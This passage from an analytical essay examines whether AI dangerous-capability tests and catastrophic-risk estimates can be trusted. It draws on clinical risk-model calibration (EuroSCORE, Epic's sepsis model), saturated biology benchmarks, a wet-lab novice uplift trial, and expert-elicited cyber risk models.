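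Even a sound result can go out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards for new techniques, monitor for unfamiliar kinds of attack, and plan how to take the model offline in an emergency. They admit that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the company can't withdraw the model, so the original argument has to cover every improvement anyone might make later.

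### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers do everything right and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures can't exclude with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 1% gives 300, which is approximately the 299 cases.

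| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

The true success rate could be anywhere below the limit, even zero, because a model with no chance of success would produce the same failures. But an attacker who can retry easily and recognise when an attempt has worked needs only one success. Attackers can often do this in computer hacking, but much more rarely in biology, where an attempt can take weeks. A hundred failures would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe if hackers could run it thousands of times.

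The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If testers repeat one bad prompt 1,000 times, they learn very little about how the model would respond to other prompts. For long tasks, testers may make only a few attempts, and five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate of 45%.

### When every model passes

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails, and in biology developers have been running out of such tests. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives an expert score of 22.1% on a virology test with images. All of Anthropic's models beat that score, including those it considered too weak to need its stronger safeguards.

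Researchers call a test like this saturated. If passing means beating the experts, the test flags every model as dangerous, including the harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. As a sign of sepsis in older patients, fast breathing was almost as uninformative.

Nobody knows what score on the virology test marks a dangerous model, so a developer who raised the cutoff would struggle to justify the new one. A cutoff of 45% would separate Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 39.7%, from the later Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 48.3%, but danger might begin at 60% or 90% instead. The expert score at least gave some reason for the original cutoff. Anthropic now reports the results of this test only to show the trend.

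Harder tests can restore the distinction for a while. Anthropic also used two long virology tasks with a cutoff of 0.8. Among models without the stronger safeguards, the best reported scores were 0.76 and 0.635, while models with those safeguards reached 0.89 and 0.912. These tasks still separated the two groups in February 2026, but they couldn't help show that a newer, more capable model was safe.

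The problem extends beyond biology. Anthropic wrote in the same report that its methods for assessing automated research were saturating, although it still judged the risk to be very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that judgment. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

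### A laboratory trial in the zone of ambiguity

Passing the quick biology tests shows neither safety nor danger when a model is in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". The obvious way to resolve this is to run slower, more realistic studies. In one that Anthropic ran, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. This 2.53-fold improvement was just under the preset cutoff of 2.8.

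The score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the improvement could have been from about 2 to 3 times, even ignoring uncertainty about the comparison group. That range includes the cutoff. Every plan also contained critical mistakes. The controlled trial therefore didn't settle the question, even with a preset cutoff, and Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway.

Planning is also different from working with real cells and chemicals in a wet lab. When Anthropic described the zone of ambiguity on 24 February 2026, it mentioned supporting an extensive wet-lab trial but didn't name it. It almost certainly meant a trial by the research non-profit Active Site, which had published its results six days earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, which counts Anthropic as a member, helped fund the trial.

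*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had equipment and goals, but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

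The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the full paper.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
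| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. People with AI got further through the procedures and completed nearly every intermediate step more often. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

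A trial can miss a dangerous model too. Its statistical power, a form of sensitivity, is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

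Assuming a false alarm rate of 5%, the trial would give a non-significant result 95% of the time if there were no effect and 64% of the time if the odds doubled. A non-significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling, so someone who had thought a doubling was 50% likely should lower that only to 40%. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

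Computer-based tests have given different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. To explain the gap, Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Better-trained users might have done better, so Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

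The forecasts for the trial are worrying for inability arguments. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 skilled forecasters and specialists in biosecurity or virology. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, well above the real figures for both. The researchers had thought that growing cells would be hard, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Experts who can't reliably say which laboratory tasks are hard may choose a proxy that is harder than the dangerous task, so a model could fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

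The results were also old by the time they came out. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. When Active Site published the study in February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used. Four new frontier models were released while the trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

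### Caution as a substitute for measurement

Developers know they can't measure their tests' sensitivity, but say that caution makes up for it. They set cutoffs below the point where they think danger begins, use easier tests as early warnings, and add safeguards when they can't rule danger out. Anthropic says it introduced protections in May 2025 because it couldn't rule danger out.

Treating an unclear result as positive is the best of these measures. It raises sensitivity even if the test is poor, but it also causes more false alarms. Anthropic found that it could run its May 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost, so false alarms at that level seem worth accepting.

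But this policy only helps when the developer has doubts. If testers leave out an important tool and get a clearly low score, nobody will doubt the result and the developer won't add safeguards. The developer also has to decide how much doubt is enough. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Doubt had been enough to trigger safeguards at the lower threshold but wasn't enough at the higher one. That may be reasonable, since the existing safeguards stayed in place and stronger ones cost more. Still, outsiders can't tell what probability of danger would have changed the decision.

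Margins have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer believes that danger begins at 80% on some test and adds safeguards at 60%. That margin is wide enough if better tools later add 15 points to a model's score, but if they add 30, a model that scored 55% will be in the dangerous range without extra safeguards. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason, but developers need some idea of how much a model will improve after testing to choose the margin. They could estimate this by retesting older models with the newest tools and publishing how far the scores rise.

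The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes frameworks with several tiers, so that developers act well before the risk becomes intolerable. It also says that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that the right combination of evidence is still unclear. Early warnings are useful as long as some of them haven't been triggered, but most of those for known biological weapons already have been.

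METR's contributor proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. If a trial shows that a model helps novices, researchers can look back and see whether the quick tests had flagged it. At two such models a year, reaching 299 would take about 150 years, but bad tests would show up much sooner. If the quick tests had cleared two of the first five models that turned out to help novices, a claim of 99% sensitivity would be very hard to defend, because tests that sensitive would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing at least two of the five.

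The proposal depends on the company being able to tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model is dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do that, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If the company has published the weights, it would learn of its mistake but could not tighten the safeguards on copies that others had already downloaded.

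## Do clinical risk models stay calibrated in use?

Many clinical risk models lose calibration in use. When a hospital in another country adopts a model, or doctors keep using it for a decade, it usually still ranks patients fairly well, but its probabilities can be half or double the true rate. Hospitals can correct the probabilities, but only with a steady supply of data on recent outcomes.

### Checking predictions against outcomes

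Surgeons use a regression model called EuroSCORE II to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,486 operations at a hospital in Bogotá. The simplest check of calibration compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who died. The average predicted risk was 3.1%, but 7.9% of patients died, 2.5 times as many as predicted.

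An average can look right when errors in opposite directions cancel out, so researchers also compare predictions with outcomes at different levels of risk. A calibration curve plots outcomes against predictions, and it follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated. The table shows the Bogotá results in four risk bands and a corrected prediction.

| Predicted risk | Operations | Average prediction | Patients who died | Corrected prediction |
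|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 733 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 2% to 5% | 530 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 5% to 10% | 162 | 6.9% | 19.1% | 17.2% |
| 10% or more | 61 | 16.8% | 32.8% | 36.1% |

The correction comes from a regression of the outcomes on the model's own predictions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the risk that best fits the observed outcomes. The calibration slope $b$ should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. The calibration intercept $a$, estimated with $b$ held at 1, should be 0. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk.

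In Bogotá the slope was 1.04 and the intercept 1.03. EuroSCORE II therefore got the relative differences in risk between patients about right but underestimated the risk for all of them. Since $e^{1.03}$ is about 2.8, the correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about 2.8. The correction fits the table well partly because it was derived from the same patients.

Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues also tested the original EuroSCORE in its additive form, which adds up points and treats the total as a percentage. It looked better on average, with 1.5 times as many deaths as it predicted. But its slope was 1.94, because it greatly underestimated the risk for the sickest patients. The researchers suspect that two errors partly cancelled out. The old score tends to overestimate risk in modern surgery, while this hospital's death rate was higher than the score accounts for.

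Good calibration on the patients used to build a model is weak evidence that it will be calibrated on others, because a regression forces the average prediction to match the event rate in its own data. Bonadia and colleagues reported nearly perfect calibration for the early warning scores and the nurses' categories in Rome. However, they seem to have fitted the probabilities to the same visits they used to check them, so it is unclear how well calibrated the probabilities would be elsewhere.

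Checking calibration also requires many outcomes. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. They call correct probabilities for every possible combination of signs a "utopic goal", so a model that is right on average at each level of risk is doing well.

### The right order and the wrong patients

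Suppose a model ranks 1,000 patients correctly by risk but doubles every probability, and suppose treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 10%.

| Patients | True risk | Model's estimate | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 2% | 4 |
| 300 | 6% | 12% | 18 |
| 200 | 8% | 16% | 16 |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 20 |

Only the last 100 patients should get the treatment, but a doctor who trusts the model treats 600. Those 600 include 54 who would otherwise die and 546 who wouldn't. The net benefit at this threshold is 54 − 546/9, or about −7 per 1,000 patients. Treating nobody would score 0, so the doctor would do better to ignore the model, even though it ranks patients perfectly. Using the true risks would score 11.

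Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulated data to find when miscalibration does this much damage. A model that overestimates risk can be worse than treating nobody if the action threshold is above the overall event rate, as it is here (10% compared with 5.8%). A model that underestimates risk can be worse than treating everybody if the threshold is below the event rate. Predictions that were too close together reduced the benefit but never made a model worse than the better of these two policies. At the low thresholds that suit people worried mainly about misses, underestimating risk is usually the greater danger.

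Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. In the example, that rate is 54 in 600, or 9%, which is just too low. To beat treating everybody, the event rate among the patients it doesn't flag has to be below the threshold. A hospital can check both conditions with two counts. These are minimum requirements, though, and Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, point out that correcting the probabilities can still bring a substantial gain.

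British doctors could choose between two equations for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and an equation from the American Framingham study that NICE had modified. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a test of both on 2 million patients in the UK. The Framingham equation ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, so anyone choosing on AUC alone would have picked it, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110. Van Calster and Vickers add that, at thresholds of around 20% and higher, using the Framingham equation was worse than treating nobody.

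### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to American hospitals, released a regression model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of patients, with about seven false alarms for each true one. An alert had a likelihood ratio of only about 2, meaning that it was about twice as likely in a stay with sepsis as in one without.

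The University of Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used criteria from public health and insurance authorities. Both results can therefore be correct, but a hospital that had read only Epic's figure would have had no reason to expect an AUC as low as 0.63.

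These figures describe ranking and missed cases, not calibration. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside tests found the first version poorly calibrated as well. Correcting the probabilities can't improve a poor ranking if the patients stay in the same order.

The model was also worse at predicting sepsis early than its scores suggested. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received medical tests or treatment.

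The Epic sepsis model's performance varied greatly between hospitals. In outside tests, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

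In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays in four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version in all four. But even after this adjustment, the cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

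The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that period. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

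### Why the probabilities go wrong

The first EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated the risk of death after heart surgery as medicine improved and the model stayed the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because patients were getting older, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, EuroSCORE predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred, yet its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports the same divergence among British patients in their seventies, whose predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

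More sophisticated algorithms don't prevent calibration from worsening over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a study of kidney injury that used 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals to build several models, including regressions and neural networks. When the researchers applied the models to patients admitted up to 2012, the AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

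Patients also differ between places. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model developed at a specialist centre will overestimate risk at an ordinary hospital unless its inputs account for the difference. The direction of the error is hard to guess. British surgeons would have expected EuroSCORE to predict too many deaths, but its successor predicted far too few in Bogotá. Tests of a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 groups of patients implied that a new group could have anywhere from 23% to 189% of the predicted deaths.

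A hospital's measurements can change even when its patients don't. A deep-learning model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture cases with similar patients whose X-rays had the same priority and came from the same kind of scanner, the AUC dropped to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on how the hospital took the X-rays. Even improving the measurements can make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to the cruder ones.

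Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its original data, produces predictions that are too extreme. Van Calster and Vickers built a model on 150 Norwegian patients who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It estimated the probability that the remaining lymph nodes contained only harmless tissue, which would make surgery useless. On 315 patients in Indiana, its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and its calibration slope was 0.53, where a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. A surgeon who skipped the operation only when the estimated probability was above a threshold between 65% and 90% would have done better to operate on everyone.

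Using fewer inputs is one way to reduce overfitting, and simpler models are sometimes better calibrated on new patients. Khan, Badhiwala and Fehlings (2020), in *Prediction of independence in bowel function after spinal cord injury*, compared two European models on 277 North American patients. The full model used muscle strength and the ability to dress the upper body, and the simplified one used muscle strength alone. On the original patients, the full model ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.848 compared with 0.837. On the new patients, the AUCs were almost equal, but the simplified model was better calibrated overall. Its intercept was 0.03, compared with −0.46 for the full model, which overestimated the chance of recovery among patients likely to do well. The slopes, 1.13 and 0.93, were fairly close to 1.

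That may have been partly luck. As Khan and colleagues print the equations, the simplified model is the full one with the dressing term removed and nothing else changed, so it can only give the same probability or a lower one. The full model's probabilities happened to be too high for these patients. With 1,250 patients in the original data and only two inputs, overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

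Developers can also cause miscalibration by how they train a model. The model in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* predicts a rare complication of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels. Its developers added extra copies or examples of the rare cases to the training data, a common way to help an algorithm learn them. The uncorrected model predicted about 18 times as many complications as occurred. Changing the intercept brought the average predicted risk into line with the observed rate, but the model still overestimated risk among the patients it rated highest.

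### When the model changes the outcome

An accurate risk model can become miscalibrated when clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of death without treatment, the hospital treats everyone above 15%, and the treatment halves the risk. Then 100 patients die instead of 200, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these results, it will predict a 10% risk for similar patients. They will no longer qualify for treatment, and deaths will return to 200 in every 1,000.

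The hospital could avoid this by estimating the risk without treatment. It would need data on similar patients who went untreated, and there may be few of them if staff follow the model closely.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Staff who see an alert may be more likely to order both, which would turn some false alarms into apparent successes. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived, so the effect was probably small. But the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, and there was no period without alerts for comparison.

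### What recalibration costs

The simplest way to recalibrate a model is to change its intercept, which raises or lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. If the predictions are also too extreme or too close together, statisticians can adjust the slope, and with enough data they can re-estimate all the weights. These corrections require recent outcomes but no new tests or measurements of the patients.

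Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues adjusted the intercept of EuroSCORE II using operations from 2019 to 2021, then tested it on operations from 2022 to early 2026. Deaths among the later patients were 2.97 times the number predicted by the original model and 1.33 times the number predicted by the adjusted one. Re-estimating all the weights added little. The adjusted model is much better but still underestimates risk, so a prediction of 6% suggests an actual risk nearer 8%.

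The hospital recorded 58 deaths in 735 operations over the first three years. With so few deaths, chance alone makes the overall death rate uncertain by roughly a quarter in either direction, and the yearly rate also varied between 4.7% and 12.6%. The suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve is 200 deaths, which would take this hospital about 12 years to record. By then, surgery might have changed enough to make the earliest cases misleading.

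Large registers ease this conflict between having enough data and having recent data. At the 2011 death rate, hospitals in Great Britain and Ireland together recorded 200 deaths after heart surgery about every three months. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that models need continuous updating or periodic refitting to counteract drift. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review, found that the main American surgical models are refitted periodically and that studies of machine-learning models often omit calibration.

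A national register can't replace local checks, because a model that is well calibrated for a whole country may be badly calibrated in one hospital. For AI catastrophes, there is neither national nor local outcome data, so developers can't use such data to correct even a model's intercept.

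## Can estimates of AI risk be calibrated well enough to act on?

Nobody can yet calibrate an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare it with. If experts say AI has raised the annual risk of a deadly epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, they could be badly wrong for a century without anyone being able to prove it. But researchers can check some of the steps behind such a figure, and some safeguards are worth having even if the figure is far too high.

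### From a benchmark score to annual damage

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed estimates so far. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. One covers moderately skilled criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

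Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. To estimate the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 groups, such as getting into a network or moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

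$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2) \times \dots$$

where $P(s_2 \mid s_1)$ is the probability of completing the second step after completing the first.

Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports. They then had to estimate how AI would change each factor, but no data link test scores to the success of real attacks. They chose two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software flaws, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. For each step, they asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve a particular task but nothing harder.

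Risk analysts call this expert elicitation, which is different from eliciting a model's abilities in a test. An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), notes that the US nuclear regulator uses the method to estimate the risks of power plants. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and revised them. The process is slow, and the ransomware scenario alone required 50 such judgements from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts.

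The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times using different experts' ranges. This gives a spread of possible annual damage instead of a single figure.

According to the results, the AI models of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increased the damage could differ more than tenfold.

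### A network that takes in new evidence

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed a related method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They object that developers' cyber thresholds treat a model as either dangerous or safe, so nobody can tell how close it is to the threshold. They would use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another.

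Suppose one node is whether a model can write expert-level phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. Analysts think this is 40% likely. A second node is whether phishing attacks will double. Analysts put that at 60% if the model has the ability and 20% if it doesn't, which gives 36% overall. If a new test raises the first probability to 90%, the second rises automatically to 56%. A full network would have many more nodes, including some for defences, and would end with a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable.

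SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but its risk models follow one type of attack from beginning to end. The Berkeley researchers start from a threshold and work back to the facts that decide whether AI has crossed it. Their approach makes it easier to include defences, but the number of judgements grows quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

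The method can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. If an expert thinks 30% of attempts succeed, and analysts give this opinion the weight of ten observations, it counts as three successes in ten attempts. If researchers then observe four successes in 40 real attempts, the new estimate is seven in 50, or 14%. Observations would soon outweigh the opinion for phishing, but there are no successes or failures to add for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the final probability still depends on what the experts thought.

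### How moderate doubts multiply

The table shows an invented ransomware scenario with four steps. The analyst is only moderately unsure about each input. Each probability could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the number of attempts by a factor of three, and the damage by a factor of five.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 33 | 100 | 300 |
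| Chance of getting into the network | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage a year | $34,000 | $8.1 million | $1.9 billion |

The highest total is about 58,000 times the lowest. The truth would be at one of these extremes only if the analyst had erred in the same direction on every factor. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out. Treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is

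$$\exp\sqrt{4(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 11$$

in either direction, so the expected damage is probably between about $0.7 million and $89 million. That is still a 120-fold range.

The errors are probably at least partly related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. An analyst who underestimates one ability is then likely to underestimate the other. Most current risk models still assume independence because the number of possible correlations grows quickly with the number of factors, from 15 pairs for six factors to 45 for ten.

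The right figure to compare with a limit on expected harm is the average across the possible values, not the best guess. Very high values raise the average more than very low ones reduce it, so even with unrelated errors the average in this example is about $23 million, nearly three times the best guess. A regulator with a limit of $20 million would find the expected harm under the limit if it used the best guess and over the limit if it used the average.

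Estimates of how much AI increases risk are more dependable than estimates of total risk. If an AI model raises the chance of each step from 30% to 40%, the expected damage rises 3.2-fold. An error in the number of attempts or the damage per attack scales the figures with and without AI equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Murray and colleagues therefore consider their results more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them. A risk threshold that limits total harm needs the less dependable estimate of total risk.

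### The forecasters' record

Estimates of biological risk depend even more on judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

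Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were therefore wrong by more than five years, even though results on an existing test are much easier to predict than an epidemic.

Parry and colleagues later asked 77 experts and superforecasters almost the same question about 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%, although the earlier experts' figures might suggest that the risk had risen fivefold that April. The two groups probably consisted mostly of different people, and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. The first group may also have assumed that a model with such a high score would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. Whatever the reason, a developer that had tied its safeguards to the 1.5% estimate would have acted on a figure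 that similar experts no longer seemed to believe.

The median also hides wide disagreement. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Knowledge of the subject didn't obviously make forecasts more accurate. When participants predicted what share of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial, the median virologist said 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, but the actual share was 5.2%. The groups were small, so the difference between them may be partly chance.

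Superforecasters have done worse on AI progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions settled from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

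Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using panels. But the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule, which can't be used for catastrophes that have never happened.

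Other surveys give much higher risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. An annual risk of 0.3% comes to only 1.5% over five years. The two surveys may be consistent, because the larger one counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. But a regulator that set a limit of 5% over five years could find AI well within or far beyond that limit, depending on the kind of harm and the panel it chose.

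### Two hundred and forty-seven years without an epidemic

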